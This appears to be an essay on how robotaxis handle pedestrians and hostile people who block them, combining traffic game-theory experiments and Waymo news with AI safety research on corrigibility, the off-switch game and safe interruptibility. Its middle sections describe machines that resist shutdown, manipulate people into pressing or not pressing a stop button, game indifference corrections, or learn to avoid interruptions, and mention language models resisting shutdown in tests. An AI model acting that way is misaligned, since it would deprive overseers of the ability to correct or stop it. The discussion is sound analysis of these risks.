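*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with human subjects and a real automated vehicle, a small open-source one-seater called OpenPodcar2. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings, starting 6 to 8 meters from the point where their path met the car's. The car never steered around anyone. Twice a second, its software checked whether the car and the pedestrian would reach that point at about the same time. If so, it picked fast or slow (half speed)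 at random, with probabilities from the model's equilibrium.

The safety precautions made the experiment strange. The car's top speed was 0.2 meters a second, about a seventh of normal walking pace, so the researchers slowed the volunteers by telling them to walk with one foot in each floor tile. An experimenter rode in the car, holding down a switch that cut power to the motors when released. The researchers told volunteers that the car was like a human driver and might let them pass or try to get in front. They also said that if the experimenter had to abort for safety, the volunteer would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

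In 572 of the 5,773 recorded data points, the pedestrian and the car were on course to collide. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these contests and the car 43%. An always-yielding car would presumably have won almost none. But the split was nearly even partly because the researchers started the car closer after each pedestrian win and farther back after each pedestrian loss, to produce more close contests.

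The distances at which pedestrians yielded are better evidence. The share who had yielded rose in an S-curve, from about zero at 4 meters to nearly everyone close to the collision point, much as the model predicts. The fit was worse within the last meter, where the model predicts roughly even odds but almost every pedestrian stopped.

To fit the curve, Soni and Fox had to treat a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay. They suggest several reasons for this implausibly low value: the car was too slow to hurt anyone, the volunteers knew that somebody would stop it, and the model also counts coming too close as a collision. In earlier experiments, the value depended heavily on the setting. Pairs of people walking toward each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing 3 seconds, but people in virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, behaved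 as if it were almost infinitely bad. The 2026 result therefore supports the idea that people yield more as the gap closes, but it is a poor guide to how strong a threat would have to be on a city street.

The experimenter had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the person with the switch and would not have been so aggressive without that protection. Three incidents are too few to measure anything, but these volunteers behaved as Millard-Ball's model predicts, acting more aggressively because they knew the car would stop.

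Some evidence counts against all of these models. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and observed 32 pairs of people. Their behavior varied widely from pair to pair and did not match the standard game-theoretic equilibrium. A car that assumed equilibrium play would be wrong about many pedestrians.

### Punishing a bully on a one-lane bridge

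The controller in Soni and Fox's car had no memory, so a volunteer who barged ahead in one crossing faced no penalty in the next. The car in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) drives courteously until somebody takes advantage of it, then penalizes that person in their next encounter.

Repeated games have long allowed for this kind of threat, but the harshest punishment may be dangerous or may cost the punisher too much. Cooper and colleagues therefore put a limit on it. One player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, responds in whatever way pays best. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment that earns the leader the most, given that response. A Stackelberg punishment adds one condition, that the follower must end up with no more than a set amount, *θ*:

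maximize *V*<sub>leader</sub> subject to *V*<sub>follower</sub> ≤ *θ*

The algorithm works backward through a tree of all possible moves, from the ends to the root. At each point it records which pairs of payoffs the leader can bring about. Where the leader moves, the leader can also choose between branches at random, so the algorithm includes any mixture of their payoffs. Where the follower moves, the algorithm keeps only the outcomes that the follower would accept, given how bad the leader could make the alternatives. At the root it picks the leader's best pair among those that give the follower at most *θ*.

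The researchers tested this in an online game. A participant drove one car toward a one-lane bridge while a computer drove another from the far side, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the computer's car always backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. In the experimental group, it also backed off, but it honked, and in the next round it punished the participant by crawling onto the bridge and sitting there for 18 seconds, honking throughout. This limited the participant's earnings for that round to 2 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the computer's car went back to driving normally.

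About 15% of participants never bullied the car. All 16 control participants who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of 31 (55%) in the experimental group, and most of those 17 stopped after a few punishments. One control participant described the car as "completely submissive". Only 32% of the control group thought their own driving had been fair, so most of them knew they were taking advantage of the car and continued because they benefited.

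The drop from 100% to 55% is large for a punishment worth a few cents, although the honking may account for some of it, since Cooper and colleagues did not test the two separately. Such a drop would be harder to achieve on a street. The punished participant met the same car again within seconds and was already identified as the one who had bullied it, whereas a robotaxi mostly encounters strangers. To punish people for past bullying, a fleet would have to recognize them, and Camara and Fox expect models of individual pedestrians to face problems under European privacy law. The punishment also requires the car to stay still, which a passenger would dislike.

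### Do people take advantage in practice?

Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as showing that pedestrians may exploit cautious vehicles. The model is the theory being tested, so it can't count as evidence for itself. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself because he kept noticing them too late.

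Other studies have had mixed results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a survey of 493 people in Australia who said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one, and a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles in which 60 participants hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But the Versailles participants accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far one. This is worrying because the yielding car encouraged them to cross in front of a driver who might not yield.

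Pedestrians may even return a car's courtesy. *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), a virtual-reality study with 37 participants in South Korea, found that people were generally more likely to give way to a car that also gave way to them. Purely selfish pedestrians would have been less likely to give way to such a car.

The clearest figures against the theory come from *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026). In dangerous encounters where one side had to give way, the pedestrian did so 46% of the time with automated vehicles and 37% with human-driven ones. The paper interprets this as caution toward unfamiliar machines, but part of the gap may come from the mix of speeds. When the vehicle was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to automated vehicles (74%) than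 to human drivers (78%). Data on dangerous encounters is also poorly suited to detecting people who step out calmly because they know the car will stop.

If people are cautious around the cars because they are unfamiliar with them, that caution should fade. Most of these studies observed people who had hardly encountered one, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about what people do once they have learned how the cars behave. People in San Francisco have had the most practice, and activists, pranksters and attackers have stopped the cars most often there. Still, the gridlock that Millard-Ball imagined has not happened. Waymo runs a busy service in the city, so most pedestrians evidently let its cars pass or delay them only briefly.

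### The opportunist and the harasser

Nearly all of this research is about people who want to cross the road. An opportunist uses the car's yielding to go first, while a harasser gains from the delay itself or from what it makes possible, such as frightening a passenger. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) expected some people to harass driverless cars by stepping in front of them just to cause disruption, as people had done to robots in shopping malls. They thought that understanding such a person's true intention would help the car.

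The difference matters in the same invented example, where the opportunist gains 10 seconds by going first. Suppose a harasser values holding a car for five minutes as much as 600 seconds of his own time. Both dislike a close approach equally, and for both, being hit would be as bad as losing 10 million seconds.

| | Opportunist | Harasser |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from stopping the car | 10 seconds | 600 seconds |
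| Average cost of close approaches | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Effect of the close approaches | Waits | Stays in the road |
| Chance of being hit needed to deter | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Above 1 in about 17,000 |

Discomfort that is enough to make the opportunist give way still leaves the harasser with a net gain worth 588 seconds. To deter him with the risk of a collision, the car would have to be 60 times as dangerous to him as to the opportunist. Since it can't reliably tell them apart, it would also be 60 times as dangerous to everyone else who stepped out. The true numbers are unknown, but the same pattern holds for any harasser who cares much more about stopping the car than a pedestrian cares about a few seconds.

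A patient car loses a few seconds to an opportunist, who leaves once he gets across, but a harasser gains more the longer the car waits. The bridge punishment would therefore backfire against a harasser, because the car would respond to his bullying by sitting still. Sequential Chicken doesn't cover him, because it assumes that both sides want to pass the crossing point quickly, and he wants to stay there.

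A close approach may also please the person blocking the car. Someone filming a protest would get better footage of a car lurching at a demonstrator than of one that waits. And if a person leaves a traffic cone on the hood and walks away, nobody is there for the car to make uncomfortable.

Real people fall between these types. The cyclists who wove in front of a reporter's Waymo in Golden Gate Park were mild harassers, and a blast of the horn might have been enough to stop them. The two men who spent ten minutes breaking the windows of Sherman Watson's car clearly wanted to do it too much for a horn to deter them. Small penalties could reduce casual interference without helping the passengers who most need help. Stronger penalties would raise the question of when force against an attacker is lawful, which game theory can't settle.

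### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has made its cars less deferential in traffic. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, collected examples from San Francisco that December: cars changing lanes in a tunnel, pulling away from a four-way stop alongside another car rather than waiting their turn, and squeezing past obstacles. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

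This is how the freezing problem affects an operator, and Waymo's response looks like a modest version of what the game theorists recommend. The change also affected pedestrians. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. He was startled and guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. The car did yield to him, so his story shows only that it waited less time before moving. Nothing Ludwick said suggests that Waymo means to threaten pedestrians, and he gave no figures for how close the cars may now come to them.

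So far, there is no sign that the newer driving style has led to more pedestrian injuries. In 2026, Waymo reported 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The figure is not broken down by software version, so it can't isolate the effect of the newer style, but a serious deterioration would probably have lowered it. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and the company recalled its software the same month. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* attributes the recall to closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. One car had been too assertive toward an officer with every right to stop it, trying to drive past a highway patrol cruiser that was deliberately holding back traffic.

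Waymo's new style has not changed how its cars respond to people standing at the bumper. Doug Fulop and Watson were both attacked after Waymo adopted it, and their cars still stayed put.

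## What a machine gains by letting a person stop it, and when the argument fails

In the crossing games, the person in front of the car is a rival for the same few yards of road. AI safety researchers have mostly studied a friendlier case, in which the person who stops a machine has information it lacks and is trying to prevent a mistake. They ask why a machine that pursues a goal would let anyone stop it, since it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. Their best answer is that a stop carries information, so a machine that is unsure what people want does better by heeding it. This answer depends on the person meaning well, and people who block robotaxis may not.

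### The shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea. Such a system must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the damage, and keep itself correctable as it builds new subsystems.

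In a small model of this problem, the machine acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected score, so the designer can influence it only through the scoring rule. A good rule must meet five conditions. The machine shuts down if somebody presses the button, has no reason to prevent the press, has no reason to cause it, builds other machines only if they obey the button too, and otherwise does its ordinary job.

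The obvious rule can reward a machine for manipulating whether people press its stop button. It gives the machine its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary score is 10 and the chance of a press is 20%. Doing nothing is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *c*. If the machine could give up one point to trick the programmers into never pressing, it would get 9, which is better than doing nothing whenever *c* is below 5. If it could instead give up one point of its ordinary score to behave alarmingly, raising the chance of a press to 60%, that would be worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × *c*, which is better than doing nothing whenever *c* is above 11. The machine leaves the button alone when *c* is between 5 and 11, but this range shrinks toward 10 as the number of points it must give up to manipulate people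 falls.

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and a reason to cause the press if the payoff is too high. Setting the payoff too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because a machine that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) still recommends building machines that want to shut down, because one that escapes control will switch itself off rather than hurt people. The paper treats the risk of manipulation as less serious than Soares and colleagues do. But on a public street, such a machine would be very easy to exploit, because it would have the same aim as anyone trying to stop it.

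Another approach is to make the machine indifferent to the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined somebody sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the designer adds a correction to the shutdown payoff:

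*f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press]

Here *U*<sub>N</sub> is the ordinary score, *U*<sub>S</sub> is the score for shutting down, and E is the average over possible outcomes. With the correction, the machine expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any score to change the odds of a press. It also won't give up any score to keep the button working. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will leave out the stop command to save even the slightest effort.

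Indifference also rewards the machine for cheating by arranging its own shutdown after a bad outcome. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the toss is 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the average score without a press would rise to 10, and the correction would add the same 10 on tails. The machine's expected score would double even though the coin's odds stayed the same.

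Soares and colleagues add that shutting down is hard to define. If a machine is putting up a building, halting its cranes at once could endanger people nearby. The same problem arises when a taxi has a passenger inside and the person who stopped it is breaking the windows.

### Does a request to stop change anything?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that machines meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results on shutdown resistance to machines that see only part of their surroundings and maximize expected reward. In its setup, a machine receives zero reward forever after shutting down, but still receives a small reward in states that people consider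 catastrophic.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that theorems like Thornley's show much about real requests to stop. Thornley's theorem concerns what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it for anything, and a request can change its behavior. A dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives the machine new information, because people rarely demand a shutdown unless something is wrong, and a machine that cares about human wishes also has a reason to comply. Thorstad also reviews tests in which some leading language models resisted shutdown, though clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance.

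Thornley's own remedy is a machine with no preference between futures of different lengths, which would therefore give up nothing to prolong its operation. Thorstad thinks this remedy sacrifices too much. In one example, a machine collects coins on a grid, and pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five. A neutral machine chooses at random between the short and the long game, however many more coins the long one offers. Neutrality would presumably also make the machine indifferent to who ended the game, so a taxi that was neutral about how long its trip lasted would have no reason to prevent a robber from ending it.

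Thorstad's point about information had already appeared in a mathematical form that is easier to extend to a hostile person.

### Why deferring can pay

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a person. The machine can take an action worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide. A rational person will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative.

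| Machine's choice | What the person gets | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | E[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | *U* if positive, otherwise 0 | E[max(*U*, 0)] |

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either one, so its average can't be lower than the average of either. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

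Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Acting is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Deferring is worth 0.95 on average, because the person lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones. The machine gains 0.5 by deferring even though it is 95% sure its plan is fine.

A machine's incentive to let a person stop it grows with the machine's uncertainty and disappears when the machine is certain. But designers can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective because it can't pick out actions worth proposing.

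Deferring is valuable because the person's decision to press the switch is linked to *U*. If the switch were pressed at random, and the machine stayed on with probability *p*, waiting would be worth *p* × E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A well-meaning person helps because they press the switch mainly when the action would do harm. The theorem doesn't cover a person who presses it for other reasons.

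### A hostile hand on the switch

The model extends easily to a hostile person, though what follows is only an illustration. Let *q* be the probability that whoever controls the switch is hostile and will always press it, and let *h* be the cost of stopping when that happens. For a taxi, *h* would include whatever the passenger suffers while the car stands still. Deferring is now worth

(1 − *q*) × E[max(*U*, 0)] − *q* × *h*

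With the same action as before and *h* equal to 2, this comes to 0.95 − 2.95*q*. Acting is still worth 0.45, so deferring wins only while *q* is below about 0.17. If acting is better than switching off, the general threshold is

*q* < (E[max(*U*, 0)] − E[*U*]) / (E[max(*U*, 0)] + *h*)

The top line is what a well-meaning person adds by catching bad actions, and the bottom line is what a hostile one takes away.

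The threshold of 0.17 applies to *q*, the chance of hostility before anyone has pressed anything. Well-meaning people press only in the 5% of cases where the action is bad, while hostile people always press. The machine should therefore keep yielding until about 80% of presses are hostile, which is the share when *q* is 0.17. The table shows how both figures change with the harm a hostile stop does.

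| Cost of a hostile stop (*h*) | Deferring wins while *q* is below | Share of presses that are hostile at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 17% |

If a hostile stop only wastes a little time, the machine should obey even when nine stops in ten are malicious, because the tenth prevents a much worse outcome. If a hostile stop exposes a passenger to something five times as bad as the accident an honest stop would prevent, obeying does more harm than good once more than about one stop in six is hostile. Putting a cone on an empty Waymo is close to the first case, while two men breaking into an occupied one is much closer to the second.

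The model is highly simplified. It assumes people are either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, and it gives the machine only one decision. It also treats *q* as fixed, although a machine that always defers will raise *q* by attracting people who want to exploit it. For example, someone might learn from a video that a cone stops a Waymo and then use one to block a car.

The off-switch argument also assumes that *U* is the same whoever is at the switch, which is reasonable for a cone, a hand signal or a false command. The assumption is wrong for a man leaning on the hood, because driving off would injure him whatever his motives, so the car may be right to stay even if he is certainly hostile. A designer can use the argument to decide when a car should discount a signal, but not when it should drive at a person.

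The original paper contains a more general result that also applies here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and derive the gain from deferring as

*Δ* = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

The function *π* is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, given *U*, and *π*′ is its slope. *C* is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. For a sensible person the slope is positive, since they are more likely to allow better actions. If the average slope is negative, *Δ* is negative too, and deferring can't be the best choice however unsure the machine is. The model was meant for fallible people, but a negative slope also describes an attacker who tries hardest to hold the car when leaving would help the passenger most.

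### People who make mistakes

A person can press the switch wrongly without malice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes the problem to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality.

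*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones. A blindly obedient robot can do no better than the person. A robot that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on that does at least as well on average, if its model of the person is right. But it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Unless the person is perfectly rational, the best robot in this model sometimes disobeys.

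The benefit can disappear if the robot's model of what the person wants is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, the model sometimes left out a feature that the person cared about. The robot then treated sensible orders as errors, disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than necessary but did no lasting damage.

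"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests a way for a robot to detect errors in its own model. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have obeyed a first order if it had followed its model. If it would not have done so nearly every time, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

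This advice assumes that the person giving orders shares the robot's goal. An attacker's orders are not even noisy evidence of what the passenger wants, so a robot that learned from them would learn to serve the attacker. The check on the model would make this worse, because the attacker's orders would fit the model badly and the robot would respond to the poor fit by obeying them.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever override a mistaken shutdown command. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues see this ability as a feature, while Ryan Carey sees it as a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that people need a shutdown button most when the machine's own reasoning has gone wrong, which is when an argument based on that reasoning is least reliable. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning,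 is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his main example, a machine's software has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a harm as a benefit, and the action it is considering has a 50% chance of being harmful. So in 5% of cases, the machine makes the person lose 50 while calculating that it is doing a great deal of good. These cases alone cause an average loss of 2.5, and nobody can gain more than 2 in the game, so the machine is worse than useless. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty formula scores the action higher than stopping, whatever the person says.

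Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down on command. A sensible person can now get 1 when the software works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The fix fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command works. Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously, and a machine with no incentive to remove it.

A robotaxi's independent collision-avoidance layer already provides something like the benefit of letting a person stop the car, because it guards against the planner's errors. But it protects an attacker in the car's path as readily as a child.

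### What each side can't see

The off-switch game assumes the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a machine may do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has code that works on one version, and only the machine knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely.

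| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2, for an average result of 1. The pair can raise that average to 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can do little damage, and the person's answer now prevents the crash.

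If a person can see everything the machine sees, the machine can always defer without loss. If the person lacks some of that information, Garber and colleagues show that telling them more, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the machine's best policy less deferential. A passer-by who waves down a robotaxi may have noticed a cable lying across the road but not that the passenger is having a heart attack. Both the car and the passer-by could be right given what they know, and a rule that always favored one would sometimes ignore what the other had seen.

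The result also assumes, as the original game does, that asking has no downside. Garber and colleagues note that earlier research showed this assumption to be necessary for the original game's main results. It isn't true in traffic, where a car that waits for an answer holds up its passenger and everyone behind it.

A person may also send a misleading signal. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer is wrong with probability *ε*, because of a bad line, self-deception or a lie, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. Rob should book without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%.

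That is far below the 17% in the hostile example, even though a reliable answer adds 0.5 in both. The percentages differ because wrong answers lead to different losses. Rob loses a booking worth 45 on average if Alice mistakenly refuses, whereas the other machine loses an action worth 1 and suffers a harm of 2. No single limit on unreliability would suit both machines.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. If listening has no drawbacks, Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself. Deferring means doing what she says, without the option of overruling her. A car could likewise treat a stranger's signal as evidence about the road without having to obey it. But Neth doesn't find this very comforting, because whether the machine then heeds a person depends on its prior beliefs about what that person wants. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers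 from specifying human preferences exactly, and specifying those prior beliefs correctly is presumably just as hard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a machine with another way to learn what people want might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the machine's sources of information as well as on calibration. A robotaxi has microphones, cameras and a connection to its operator, so it needs a stranger's opinion less than the machine in the game does. If the connection works, asking the operator may be better than obeying or overruling the stranger.

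*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch argument applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a method for altering any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. It also mentions a requirement from Carey and Tom Everitt that shutdown itself should cause no harm, but leaves this to the machine's original goal. Much of the problem therefore remains for a taxi with an attacker outside, because stopping causes the harm.

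### Learning from interruptions

A machine can learn to avoid being switched off even if it never reasons about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a worker has to switch it off and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for the outdoor job is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the outdoor job matters more and the worker never meant to discourage it.

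One solution is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard training method, already does this because it values each action by the best thing the robot could do next, whatever it actually does. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot really takes next, even if a person forced it, so interruptions affect its estimates unless the method is slightly changed. The proof that this approach works requires the robot to ignore some interruptions early in training so that it explores enough. Its chance of obeying must rise toward certainty over time.

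*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of whether a machine will avoid being interrupted. A tile on the machine's route interrupts it half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. The highest-scoring route includes a detour to the button, but a safely interruptible machine ignores the button.

For a taxi fleet, it would matter who interrupted the cars. If its routing software learned from every delay, the fleet would start to avoid streets where people stopped its cars. That would be sensible if those people were robbers, but not if they were police at a checkpoint or parents outside a school. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this difficulty by assuming that interruptions come only through channels the designers have chosen, such as a remote control or a digitally signed message. They say they don't want a machine that is interruptible "by anyone at any time", which a car on a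 public street nearly is.

### Letting the machine judge a stop

All this suggests that a machine should sometimes disregard a hostile stop. The best argument against this is that a machine allowed to resist stops it judges illegitimate could also resist legitimate ones, even without bad intentions. Suppose a car's software has failed to detect a child behind the rear wheel, and a stranger who has seen the child runs up and hammers on the window. Because the software has missed the child, nothing in its data shows that the car needs to stop, and the stranger's warning looks like an attack.

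In the hostile-switch example, deferring is worth 0.89 if *q* is really 0.02. A machine that wrongly estimates *q* at 0.3 will act instead and get 0.45, about half as much, and in one case in twenty it will cause the harm of 10 that somebody was trying to prevent. More careful calculation won't help if the estimate of *q* comes from the faulty part.

Soares and colleagues have a related worry about adding exceptions and penalties to a machine's goal. If a machine has an incentive to get around its programmers but loses points for deceiving them, it still has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception misses. They compare such patches to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. An exception for hostile stops could have the same flaw. If a car scored points for finishing trips, training could push it to interpret scenes so that the person in the way didn't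 count as someone it had to stop for.

Robotaxis have already resisted a legitimate stop without any exception that lets them override hostile people. The Waymo that tried to drive past a highway patrol cruiser holding back traffic had misread the situation, and nothing suggests that it classed the officer as a threat. Such an exception would have given the same software another way to wrongly resist a legitimate stop.

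This argument is convincing when the people stopping the machine are responsible for it. If the operator orders a car to stop, the car should stop, whatever it concludes about the operator's motives. This is compatible with Carey's proposal, because a small module can check a message's digital signature without assessing whether the order is wise. Who besides the operator should have such a signature is a separate question. The argument does not extend to strangers, because corrigibility never included them. Soares and colleagues wrote about programmers correcting their own system, and a taxi that drives away from a robber is not resisting that kind of correction.

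Signatures can't settle every case, though. The most valuable stop in the example comes from the stranger who has seen the child, and he has no signature. A car that ignored everyone without credentials would be safe from false commands but much more dangerous to people around it. Cars therefore have to give strangers' stops some weight, and unless they always obey, they have to use judgement.

Designers can still limit the consequences of that judgement. The −10 in the example stands for a serious accident, which is a real possibility if the car overrides a stop by driving forward past the person. Suppose the car may only back away along an escape path it has checked, and that a mistaken override then scores −1 instead of −10. Because a mistake does less harm, the car can be less sure that the person is hostile before it leaves. With *h* still at 2, leaving becomes the better choice once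 about 26% of such stops are hostile, compared with 80% before.

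## Who has the right to stop the machine

Anyone near a robotaxi has a right not to be hit, whatever their motives, so the car must try not to run over even a robber, who has no authority over it. Few people also have the right to direct the car. A police officer does, so it should stop, wait or turn when she tells it to. Arguments about robotaxis often confuse these two rights.

In 1913, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a claim, which other people have a duty to respect, from a power, which lets its holder change other people's duties. A pedestrian in the road has a claim, while an officer who closes the road uses a power, because the closure gives drivers a new duty to stay off it.

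A car stops for a bystander to avoid hurting him, not because he has authority over it, and it would stop for a man asleep on the road for the same reason. It may leave if it can back away without endangering him. An officer's order, by contrast, still binds the car after she has stepped onto the sidewalk. An attacker may lose part of his claim to safety under the law of self-defense, and blocking a car never gives him a right to direct it.

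### A bumper, a cone and a warning

One of the men who attacked Sherman Watson's Waymo held its bumper. He was entitled to the same care as any pedestrian, so the car could not drag him or drive over him. But he had no right to make it open a door, end the trip, or keep waiting once he let go. The car could look for a chance to leave without endangering him.

A cone on the hood is different because it can't be injured and works only as a signal. Road crews use cones to show that a lane is closed, and they have permission from whoever runs the road. An activist who puts one on a car uses the same signal without that permission. The car still has reasons to pause, since there could be a trench ahead or the cone could be covering a sensor. But a remote assistant can check for such problems through the cameras, and after that the car has no duty to treat the cone as an order.

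A passer-by who shouts that a child is under the car is in no danger herself and has no authority, but she may know that someone else is in danger. The car should stay still until somebody has checked, but she can't make it stay longer. If each check takes 30 seconds and 999 warnings in 1,000 are pranks, passengers would wait a little over eight hours in total for each child found, which is plainly worth it. A robber could shout the same thing, but a check would expose the lie, provided that the car or its remote staff can see underneath.

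### The operator and the state

The operator is the car's main principal, meaning a body whose instructions the car should follow. The shutdown models give good reasons for a car to stop when its operator tells it to, without judging the motive. The car should take more care with an order to move, because someone may be in the way.

State regulators can overrule the operator without anyone having to block a car. In November 2026 the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it offered the service, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving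 cars* (2026). The order therefore also changed how Waymo's cars drove in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no power.

### How police and firefighters reach a driverless car

A human driver who ignores a police officer's signal can be fined or jailed. If a driverless car doesn't recognize the signal, the officer needs somebody to talk to. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, deals mainly with that need. Its rules took effect on July 1, 2026, as section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), and they set four time limits.

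| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official standing at the car to a remote employee | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency geofencing message | 2 minutes |
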